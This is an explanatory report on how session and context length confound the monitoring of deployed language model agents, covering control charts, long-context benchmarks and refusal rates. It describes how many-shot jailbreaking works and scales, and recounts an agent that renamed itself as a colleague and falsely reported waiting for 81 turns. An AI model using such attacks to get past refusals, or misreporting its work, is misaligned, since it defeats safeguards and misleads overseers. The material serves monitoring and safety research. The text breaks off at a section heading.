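# Context length as a hidden covariate when monitoring deployed language model agents

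## How session length can mislead a monitor

A language model agent is a language model with tools that let it act, such as by running code, searching files, calling other services or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's models, uses essentially this definition. Companies that deploy agents usually monitor a rate, such as the share of runs that fail. This rate depends on the length of the runs, which can change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

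The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each time it acts, its input includes the operator's instructions, the tool definitions, the user's messages, its own earlier output and any tool results. The context length is the number of tokens in this input. The context window is the largest context length a model accepts, which is 1 million tokens on Anthropic's current models and 200,000 on others, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*. A session is one continuous run of an agent. Each turn includes the earlier turns, so context length normally grows during a session. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as context length grows.

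### What a monitor counts

A monitor is any procedure, human or automatic, that scores sessions or actions and can raise an alarm. It may count failed tasks, refusals, policy violations, or actions that a reviewer flags as suspicious. There is no agreed list of what a monitor should count. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes six kinds of monitoring, which range from checking whether a system still works as intended to tracking its large-scale effects on people. One participant in the workshops for the report complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

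OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes a language model monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and assigns a severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times (0.135%).

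These figures come from replayed tasks rather than live traffic. OpenAI kept the preceding conversation from each past task fixed and had each model write only the final turn, because other differences in real usage would confound the comparison. Both models therefore continued from the same history, at the same length. A monitor of live traffic cannot control which conversations it receives or how long they are.

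### Control charts and two kinds of shift

The standard tool for monitoring a rate over time is the control chart, a running plot with limits that trigger an alarm when a point crosses them. Walter Shewhart developed it at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. IEEE's *Control charts* describes the usual form, in which a centre line marks the process average and two limits lie three standard deviations above and below it. The process is in control while it behaves as it did in the reference period used to calculate the average. Any alarm while the process is in control is a false alarm.

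The average run length is the mean number of cases, or plotted points, before the chart signals. It should be long while the process is in control and short after a real change. Analyse-it, a maker of statistical software, gives the usual figure of one false alarm in about 370 points, because 0.27% of normally distributed measurements fall outside the limits by chance. A chart with one point a week would have a false alarm about every seven years. Other designs, such as the CUSUM, add up evidence case by case.

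This arithmetic holds only if the cases still resemble those of the reference period. A covariate is a measured property of each case that helps predict its outcome, and it is hidden when the monitor does not record or use it. Covariate shift is a change in the kinds of cases that arrive. Concept shift is a change in how outcomes depend on the case, so that the same kind of session fails more or less often than before. Operators mostly run monitors to catch concept shift, for instance after a model update.

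People often use "drift" for both changes in the agent and changes in the prompts it receives. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) groups silent updates by a model's provider, changes in what users send, and loss of quality from longer prompts into one class. A silent update can change how the agent handles every prompt, while longer prompts can raise the failure rate even though the agent would handle any given prompt as before.

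### An invented example

Suppose an operator runs 2,000 sessions a week and sorts them into short, medium and long bands. The length mix is the share of sessions in each band. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Short: share (failure rate) | Medium: share (failure rate) | Long: share (failure rate) | Pooled rate | Expected failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 70% (1%) | 25% (3%) | 5% (8%) | 1.85% | 37 |
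| Longer sessions, same agent | 40% (1%) | 35% (3%) | 25% (8%) | 3.45% | 69 |
| Shorter sessions, worse agent | 85% (1%) | 13.5% (3%) | 1.5% (16%) | about 1.5% | 30 |

The pooled rate is the average of the bands' failure rates, weighted by each band's share. For the reference period, it is 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.85%. The standard deviation of a weekly rate is √(0.0185 × 0.9815 / 2,000), or about 0.30 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 2.75% (55 failures) and the lower limit is about 0.95%.

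If users then bring longer work and the mix moves to 40/35/25, the expected failure rate rises to 3.45% and the chart signals in about 19 weeks out of 20, even though the failure rate within each band has not changed. The 32 extra failures a week affect users, but the alarm is false if read as evidence that the agent has become worse, and an engineer who looks for a faulty update will not find one.

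A shift in session length can also hide a real decline in performance. Suppose the failure rate in long sessions doubles from 8% to 16% while the mix moves to 85/13.5/1.5. The change in mix lowers the pooled rate by 0.475 percentage points, and the doubling adds back only 0.12. The pooled rate falls to about 1.5%, well inside both limits, so the agent appears on the chart to have improved slightly.

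The shift in mix only partly explains this miss. If the mix had stayed at 70/25/5, the doubling would have raised the pooled rate to just 2.25%, and the chart would have signalled in roughly one week out of sixteen. A pooled chart detects problems in a small band poorly. Charting the long sessions separately helps, but because only 30 of them arrive each week in this scenario, a separate chart with limits set in the same way would signal in only about one week out of five.

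### Exposure and degradation

Long sessions in the example fail eight times as often as short ones, but the agent may not be behaving worse in them. A longer session contains more actions, and each action is a chance to fail. If every action carries the same independent risk h, a session of n actions fails with probability 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. With h at 0.1%, a session of 20 actions fails 2% of the time and one of 400 actions fails 33% of the time. This effect is called exposure, and it differs from degradation, in which h itself rises as the session or its context gets longer.

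In statistics, the hazard is the risk of failure at a given step if nothing has failed before it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write the chance of getting through N steps as the product of (1 − hazard) over those steps, so the hazard can vary from step to step. They list repeated exposure separately from drift and suggest measuring exposure as hazard per opportunity.

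It is hard to settle whether the hazard is constant. Toby Ord (2025) proposed that it is in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, after studying how agents' success falls with the time a human needs for the task. On that model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length it completes half the time, and it completes tasks about a third that long 80% of the time. By 2026, Ord had concluded that hazards decline as a task goes on.

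Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that pooled curves of success against task length cannot establish a falling hazard either, because the long tasks and the short tasks are different tasks. If each task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the successes at long lengths come mostly from the easier tasks, so the pooled curve looks like a falling hazard. A rising hazard within every task can produce the same curve. An operator who plots failure rate against session length faces the same ambiguity.

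Zhao controlled for exposure, the number of steps where a model could make a mistake, by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the same chained arithmetic task at two lengths. Each step multiplied the previous value by one listed number and added another, and the 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. Over 100 chains with eight runs each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Exposure cannot explain the gap, since both counts cover the same 24 steps.

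A further experiment traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added 144 tokens. Asking for more steps while the lists stayed the same made little difference. On a second model, the longer lists explained about half of the drop. Synthetic arithmetic on small models differs greatly from the work of a commercial coding agent, so the size of the drop should not be assumed to carry over. Its direction still counts against treating length as pure exposure, where a longer session only adds opportunities for an event to occur.

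An agent's own mistakes can raise the hazard too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) edited the history that a model read to vary the number of errors in it. With an error-free history, accuracy still fell in later turns, which they attribute to the long context. As they injected more errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. According to the summary of their work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were no less prone to the effect of injected errors, but letting the model reason before answering removed that effect.

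Counting failures per action instead of per session corrects for long sessions having more chances to fail, but not for any decline in the agent's performance as a session goes on. It also gives long sessions more weight. If sessions of 20 and 400 actions arrive in equal numbers, about 95% of all actions come from the long ones. Anthropic notes that its own sample of individual tool calls overrepresents deployments that make many calls in sequence. The per-action failure rate therefore still changes with the mix of session lengths whenever risk per action differs between short and long sessions.

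### What "length" can mean

The most obvious measure of session length is the number of tokens in the model's context when it acts, but a monitor can also use the share of the context window they fill. A session of 150,000 tokens fills three quarters of a 200,000-token window but only 15% of a 1-million-token one, so moving to a model with a larger window would shift every session into a lower band even if its content stayed the same. It is unclear whether the share is the better predictor. Wang and colleagues cite a simulated vending business in which every tested model had runs that broke down, and the breakdowns did not coincide with the window filling up.

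Turns, tool calls and elapsed time each measure something else. The vending simulation uses more than 20 million tokens on simple decisions, while another benchmark sets a time budget of up to eight hours. Elapsed time also depends on the system's speed. Anthropic notes that a more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and that parallel subagents shorten a turn while more ambitious requests lengthen it.

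Context length can also drop in the middle of a session. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a service that summarises the conversation once the input passes a set number of tokens, so that work can continue from the summary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a more selective method that clears old tool results or blocks of earlier reasoning. Some chat products drop the oldest material first. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's coding agents also compact their history. An agent may therefore have worked for hours but have only a short summary in its context when it makes its next decision. A monitor that records only the final context length would classify that session as short, while recording only the total tokens would not show that the model was reading a short prompt.

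Length may be a result of failure as well as a predictor of it. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, since repeated failures can stretch twenty operations into eighty. In one of their examples, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The failure made the session long, so a monitor whose expected failure rate rises with final length would partly discount the failure it should catch. Context length at the time of each action is less affected, though earlier errors still inflate it.

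Some monitors already collect much of the data needed. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) logs the context ratio, run depth, latency, retries and whether tool calls succeed at every step. But not everyone can link such records into sessions. Anthropic can do so in Claude Code, its own coding product, but has no reliable way to do so for requests that customers send through its API.

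Even when session length is recorded perfectly, it is correlated with other covariates, such as task difficulty and user experience. Harder tasks tend to take more steps and more tools, and people supervise them differently. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions, and the experienced users also interrupted it more often. The product's longest turns had been growing in the months before January 2026, and its user base then doubled by mid-February. A change in the mix of session lengths may therefore also reflect a change in who is using the agent and for what. If length predicts failure partly because longer sessions tend to involve harder work, an influx of users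 with long but easy tasks would change the failure rate among long sessions. A monitor that adjusted only for length would wrongly flag this as a change in the agent.

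## The same task with more text around it

Several research groups have given models the same task while changing only the amount of surrounding text, to separate the effect of length from that of task difficulty. Most models do worse as the text grows, but the loss ranges from nothing to nearly all of a model's accuracy, depending on the model and the task.

### Finding one sentence in a long document

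The usual test of a long context window is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides a sentence (the needle) in a long document and asks a question that the sentence answers. By 2025, leading models scored almost perfectly. *Context Rot* (2025), from the AI retrieval company Chroma, argues that this test is too easy because the question and the needle usually share words. Chroma ran harder versions of it on 18 models, with eight input lengths and eleven needle positions for each combination of needle and document.

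The researchers wrote eight needles for each of two questions, some close to the question in meaning and others only loosely related. The stronger models could match even the loosely related pairs in short inputs. As the researchers added irrelevant text, accuracy fell faster on the loosely related pairs than on the close ones. The question and needle stayed the same as the input grew, so the difficulty of the match cannot explain the decline.

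They then added distractors, sentences that nearly answer the question. If the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with input length. Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one. A monitor that counts only wrong answers would therefore miss much of the decline in the Claude models.

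All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the document's sentences, which left its length and topic unchanged. Chroma does not explain why, but the result means that a token count captures only part of what makes an input hard.

Two other tests changed the task as well as the length. In one, models answered 306 questions about past chats, given either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version, but with the long one the models also had to find the relevant parts. In the other, models copied a string of 25 to 10,000 words in which a single word differed from the rest, such as "apples" among repetitions of "apple". Copies became less accurate as the string grew. A longer copy offers more chances to err, but Chroma's score adjusts for length, so a constant error rate per word would have left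 the score roughly unchanged.

### Separating length from retrieval

A model can fail on a long input because it does not find the relevant text, or because it finds the text and uses it badly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out the first cause. They split short problems into evidence (such as the description of a maths problem) and a question, then inserted filler between the two. The evidence stayed in one block at the start, where models find text most easily. The problems came from three standard benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and HumanEval (programming), and from an addition task in which the model sums three of 50 listed numbers.

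In a separate run, the researchers asked each model to copy out the evidence and the question, and accepted only exact copies. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, copied 97% of the MMLU problems, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question. Its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral-7B, another small open model, could still copy 99% of the addition problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them fell from 68% to 2%.

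The paper's abstract reports losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models. These figures are percentage points, and both match results for the two small open models with essay filler. The range omits smaller losses, such as Llama's 5.4 points on GSM8K at 7,500 tokens. Retrieval was also imperfect in the worst case, since Llama could copy only 83% of the problems exactly when it lost 85 points on the addition task.

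A model that can copy the evidence on request may not have consulted it while solving the problem, so Du and colleagues changed the filler. They first replaced the essays with blank space to reduce distraction, then moved the blank space in front of the evidence so that the question came directly after the evidence. Finally, they put the filler back between the evidence and the question and masked it so that the model could not attend to it. With masking, the model processed the same evidence and question as in the short version, only further apart. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each filler.

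| Task (approximate accuracy without filler) | Essays in between | Blank space in between | Blank space before the evidence | Masked filler in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (96%) | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K (87%) | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU (63%) | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval (57%) | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

On MMLU, the type and position of the filler hardly mattered, as one would expect if length alone caused the loss. On addition and HumanEval, the loss was much smaller when the evidence stood next to the question, so distance seems to matter as well. No variant removed both the distance and the visible filler, and each may do harm separately. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little.

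There is less evidence on the three commercial models. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude Sonnet model only with blank filler, and did not test their retrieval because the models sometimes refused to recite long inputs. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini gained 6.2 points on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens. Claude appears to have lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its published results for two other tasks are identical, which suggests an error in the table.

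The results suggested having the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to its 70.6% without filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on an established long-context benchmark. The method works only if the model recites the right text, and Du and colleagues note that retrieval failures made the open models worse on that benchmark. Adding this step to an agent also changes how the agent's failure rate depends on context length.

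### Search agents that give up early

Essays and blank space are poor substitutes for an agent's history, which is full of its own searches and dead ends. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four large open models as they searched for answers to difficult questions. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, GLM-4.7 gave up or offered a wrong answer it was unsure of in 58.2% of runs, and Qwen3.5 did so in 53.4%. None of these models' runs on the benchmark ended because they filled the context window or ran out of turns.

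Accuracy dropped sharply in longer runs, and the main failures shifted from confident wrong answers to giving up and unsure wrong answers. But harder questions also take longer, which is the problem Zhao identified in plots of success against task length. Xia and colleagues partly address it by measuring the share of steps in which the agent made no progress. Giving up and unsure wrong answers generally became more common with run length among runs with a similar share of these steps, and with the share of these steps among runs of similar length.

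Telling the models to keep searching barely helped (GLM-4.7's rate went from 58.2% to 57.8%). Shortening the context helped much more. The table shows Qwen3.5's results on the same questions when the system summarised its history at different lengths.

| History summarised at | Correct | Gave up, or unsure and wrong | No answer | Mean tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
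| 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 41.7 |
| 48,000 tokens | 45.2% | 7.2% | 26.4% | 50.6 |
| 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |

A summary removes the record of failed attempts along with the tokens, so this experiment does not isolate length either. It does show that a monitor's results depend heavily on what it counts. Between the first row and the last, the model did not change and its accuracy rose by less than 12 points. Yet a monitor that counted give-ups and unsure answers would show the problem almost gone, while one that counted unfinished runs would show a new failure in 38% of cases.

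### When the average hides the change

Irrelevant text barely changes the average accuracy of some newer models, but it can still change their accuracy on individual questions. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) compared each model's accuracy on benchmark questions with and without 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words placed in front of them. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, did not change, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

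Each model answered every question 20 times with the filler and 20 times without it. For question i, let Δᵢ be the accuracy with the filler minus the accuracy without it. The average of Δᵢ is the change in the benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues also report instability, the average of |Δᵢ|, which counts gains and losses alike, and worst-tail degradation, the average loss among the 10% of questions whose accuracy fell most. Random variation in the answers would make both measures positive even if the filler changed nothing, so the researchers estimated this effect from the answers without filler and subtracted it.

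| Model and benchmark | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA (graduate-level science) | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

A monitor that tracks only averages would miss this. Suppose an agent handles ten recurring jobs in equal numbers, and a product change lengthens every prompt. The failure rate rises by 18 points on one job and falls by 2 points on each of the other nine. The overall rate stays the same, so a chart of it would not reveal the problem, even if the chart adjusted for length. But the agent is now much less reliable for the customer who depends on the job that got worse.

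It is also hard to predict which jobs will go worse. Changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.00 across pairs of models. A model update could therefore leave the average unchanged while moving the failures from one customer to another. Which questions are affected also depends on the amount of filler. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Results tended to change more on questions that a model answered inconsistently without filler, but the inconsistency did not predict whether the model would do better or worse on them.

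These figures probably overstate the problem for deployed agents, which usually reason before acting. Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off in their main tests, or set it as low as the model allowed. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. More reasoning did not always reduce the degradation further, and performance on some questions still fell sharply at the highest reasoning settings.

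### Proposed mechanisms

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models overlook information in the middle of a long input, which offered an early explanation for why they do worse as inputs grow. Later results make position a weak general explanation. Chroma found no notable difference between positions when models had to retrieve one fact from a long text, although in its copying test they placed the one differing word correctly more often when it came early. Du and colleagues found that performance fell even when the evidence was at the very start or directly before the question, the two most favourable positions.

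Another proposal is that attention spreads too thinly. When a model processes a token, its attention mechanism gives the earlier tokens weights that sum to one. In a longer context, more tokens share that total, so the relevant ones may get less. This would fit the findings that distractors do harm and that essays cause larger losses than blank space. But masked filler gets no weight, and Llama still lost about 20 to 50 points with it. Neither study measured the attention weights, so the support is indirect.

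Du and colleagues favour the explanation that models may handle long distances between related pieces of text badly because they rarely train on such examples. The masking experiment is the best evidence for this, because it changed only the positions of the evidence and question. But the explanation does not explain why blank space in front of the evidence also hurt performance, and the researchers did not retrain a model on more long examples to see whether the loss disappeared. Training seems to matter in other ways too. When Zhang and colleagues tested successive versions of the open model OLMo 3, instability rose substantially after the stage in which the model learns from example answers, though this comparison is observational.

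Another proposed explanation is that models tend to favour words already in the context, but Zhang and colleagues still saw answers change when they used made-up words to minimise overlap with the questions. They also cite a 2026 study by Rodionov and colleagues, who found that long irrelevant context can make models reason for less time. For agents, the content of the history may also matter, since performance was worse after a record of failure in both Xia and colleagues' study and the earlier error-injection experiments. No single mechanism fits all the results, so a monitor has to estimate the effect from its own data.

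### The strongest models of late 2026

The models in the Chroma and Du studies date from 2025 or earlier, and retrieval from long inputs has since improved greatly. In MRCR, the most widely reported test, a long conversation contains several similar requests and the model must retrieve a particular one. For the version with eight such requests, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison from March, reports a score of 36.6% for GPT-5.4 at 512,000 to 1 million tokens. By September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in that range and 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, compared with 73.8% and 91.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have solved one of the field's ongoing challenges.

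These scores support that view for retrieval up to about half a million tokens, but scores still decline on tasks that require more than retrieval. In GraphWalks, a model must trace connections through a large network described in its input. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million on the version where the model explores the network outward from a starting point. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Part of this drop reflects harder problems, because a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger network, as Chroma points out.

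Anthropic also states that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks". Its example is a card game in which access to notes stored in files improved the model's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. That is good evidence that the model uses notes well, but it is not a comparison of the same task at different context lengths.

High retrieval scores don't show whether a model uses what it retrieves equally well at every length, and Llama and Mistral did not. Even a small remaining gap could affect a sensitive chart. In the previous section's invented example, the upper limit was 0.9 percentage points above the average failure rate. Suppose sessions of more than 512,000 tokens failed 3.7 points more often than others, which is the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two MRCR scores. Moving a quarter of all sessions into that range would then raise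 the overall rate by about 0.9 points, roughly the distance to the limit. Benchmark misses are not session failures, and few products may see such a shift, but the effect is still large enough to matter.

### The shape of the curve

A monitor that adjusts for length needs a curve of expected failure against length, and the published results do not suggest one standard shape. A straight line would fit Mistral's losses on MMLU reasonably well, since they grew gradually from 13.9 points at 7,500 tokens to 16.9 at 15,000 and 20.3 at 30,000. It would fit Llama's losses on the addition task badly, because they came in steps, reaching 59 points by 7,500 tokens, barely changing by 15,000, and then rising to 85 by 30,000.

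Abrupt drops also occur in newer models. According to CodingFleet, a blog that compares models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 84.9% on MRCR between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens but 26.3% at 1 million. The drop could occur anywhere between those lengths. If an operator put all sessions above 256,000 tokens in one band, the band's failure rate could change greatly as session lengths shifted within it, and on a chart this would look like a change in the agent.

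A newer model does not always have a flatter curve. CodingFleet's blog lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2% on MRCR at 1 million tokens, whereas its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 76%. The blog is a weak source for exact figures, but a drop of that size would make the old curve useless after an update. The operator would need to estimate a new curve for each model, and ideally for each kind of task, since Llama lost 85 points on addition but only 12 on GSM8K with the same filler.

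A curve is also a poor guide to lengths beyond its data. GPT-5.2 looked nearly perfect on MRCR, scoring 98.2% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but its published results stopped at 256,000 tokens, the limit of its context window. *Long Context Benchmarks* points out that the decline beyond that length became visible only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to 1 million tokens. An operator who switches from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 will have no reference data for the longest sessions, where the failure rate is most likely to differ.

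## Refusals under long context: many-shot prompts and padded tasks

Operators monitor refusals as well as accuracy. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the share they refuse is a common measure of whether that training holds. This rate also depends on context length, but less predictably than accuracy does. In one experiment with padded tasks, one model refused far more often as the context grew, and another refused far less often.

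### Many-shot jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, the real request follows a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Each exchange is called a "shot".

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), tested the method on models including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. On Claude 2.0, it had no effect with five shots but worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful answers to requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

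The researchers also measured how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer, which can reveal a change while actual harmful answers are still very rare. They fitted a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C·n⁻ᵅ + K

P is the probability of the harmful answer after n shots, and E is an average over many questions. The left side falls as harmful answers become more likely. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls as n increases, and K is the level it approaches as n grows without limit. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with its intercept set by C and its slope by α. In that case, if α were 0.2, each doubling of the number of shots would lower the left side by 13%.

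The same kind of curve describes ordinary in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by seeing examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues found power laws on six harmless benchmarks, including trivia and common-sense questions. They took this as some evidence that jailbreaking and in-context learning share a mechanism, although different mechanisms can produce similar curves. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples.

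### What fine-tuning changed

Standard safety training raised the intercept of the power law but did not reduce the exponent. The researchers then trained models on harmless replies to attacks of up to ten shots, with the same result. The models became safer at any given number of shots, but doubling the number of shots still made a harmful answer more likely.

The formula gives the size of this delay. Suppose K is zero and harmful answers become common once the left side falls to some level L. That happens at n = (C/L)^(1/α) shots. With α at 0.2, a 20% increase in C multiplies the required number of shots by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, so a model that used to fail at 100 shots would now fail at about 250. The model would appear fixed in a 100-shot test, but users with longer inputs could still get harmful answers.

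Changing the prompt worked better in one test. The attack succeeded 61% of the time with 205 shots and requests for deceptive content. Placing warnings before and after the input cut this to 2%, but adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anthropic said in its blog post about the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that it had put some mitigations in place and was still studying how prompt-based ones affect its models' usefulness.

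In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) challenged the finding that fine-tuning cannot change the exponent. Panickssery had also co-written the original study. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on attacks of 8 to 65 shots, each ending in an appropriate reply. For attacks meant to make the model insult the user, the slope went from −0.013 to about zero. Fine-tuning essentially eliminated successful attacks at the longest prompts tested, which had 48 shots for most datasets, and the model also refused fewer harmless requests.

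The longer training examples may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and data. The slope was also not zero on every dataset. On one, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context window they used.

### What developers have reported since

Research on many-shot jailbreaking continued in 2026. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) likens the effect of the accumulated examples to a small amount of fine-tuning, and proposes countering it with a single fixed safety example, without retraining.

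Developers' safety reports do not always show how refusals change with context length. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, the model carried out 8% of the requests with reasoning and 10% without. It does not break these figures down by context length. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports 14% with reasoning and 4% without. For ordinary chat, the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses an earlier test of single-turn requests, which cannot measure refusals late in a session.

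Anthropic also runs multi-turn safety tests. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation than previous models did. An operator would still need refusal rates at several context lengths to plot how refusal changes with length.

### Examples or length?

In the original experiments, every added shot also made the input longer, so the main curves don't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of length. One test partly separated them by varying which categories the shots came from. The attack failed on requests for deceptive content when all the shots came from the discrimination category. It worked about as well as with matching examples when the shots came from many categories, even though none of them was deception. Length alone was therefore not enough to make Claude 2.0 comply, and the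 content of the examples mattered.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that context length was the main factor. They tested open models from the Llama and Qwen families on 50 clearly harmful requests, with up to 128,000 tokens of text before each request. To separate length from the number of shots, they built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples, each set 128,000 tokens long. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 88%, 85% and 80% of the requests respectively, so a sixteenfold increase in shots made little difference.

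They also replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, essays, or meaningless placeholder text. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-70B answered when the prompt contained each type of filler. Without filler, it answered about 3%.

| Filler | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 0% | 2% | 1% | 4% | 4% | 85% |
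| Harmless questions and answers | 57% | 45% | 33% | 1% | 0% | 33% |
| Essays | 86% | 91% | 79% | 47% | 17% | 15% |
| Meaningless text | 48% | 56% | 45% | 28% | 29% | 95% |

The table supports the claim that harmless text can weaken refusals, but not the claim that length matters more than content. At the same length of 8,000 tokens, the model answered 2% of the requests after harmful examples and 91% after essays. With only 50 requests, each rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, far too small to explain this gap. The effect of length also changes direction within each row. With essays, for example, the rate peaks at 8,000 tokens and then falls to 15%.

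A result on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, may help explain why harmful examples had so little effect at most lengths. Before instruction tuning, harmful examples made the model more likely to comply and harmless ones did not. The instruction-tuned model was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training its Llama 3.1 models against many-shot attacks. This training may have taught the model to recognise the attack rather than to judge the final request equally well in any context, though Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

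The experiments with harmless filler all used an opening instruction that already pushed the model to comply. Kim and colleagues report results with a neutral instruction only for harmful examples. With those examples, at 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B answered 92% of the requests and Llama-3.1-70B answered 78%, but Qwen2.5-72B answered only 4% and Llama-3.1-8B answered none. At half that length, no model exceeded 10%. The study therefore does not show that a long, harmless session makes a model comply with a plainly stated harmful request.

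The sharp rise near the end is also hard to interpret because 128,000 tokens is the largest context these models support, so the rise might depend on the number of tokens or on the share of the context window they fill. Commercial models may behave differently. When the filler was repeated examples, harmful or harmless, Gemini 1.5 Pro complied less often at full length than with no filler.

### Explicit requests in newer models

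In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) included a control condition that is closer to ordinary use. They gave 15 models 100 harmful requests, each stated word for word in the input. The average share of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000.

Most of the models barely changed. Nine of the 15 were safe at least 98% of the time at 64,000 tokens, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 100% at every length. But Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 72% and then 55% as the context grew. Without it, the average at 64,000 tokens would be about 97%. An operator using Gemini 3 Flash who relied on the average would greatly underestimate the effect of length.

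Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it fully met the harmful request, so confused or incomplete answers counted as safe, along with refusals. Gemini 3 Flash's safety score therefore cannot have declined because the model lost track of the task. The stable scores of other models are harder to interpret, because some answers counted as safe may have failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

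### Padding an agent's tasks

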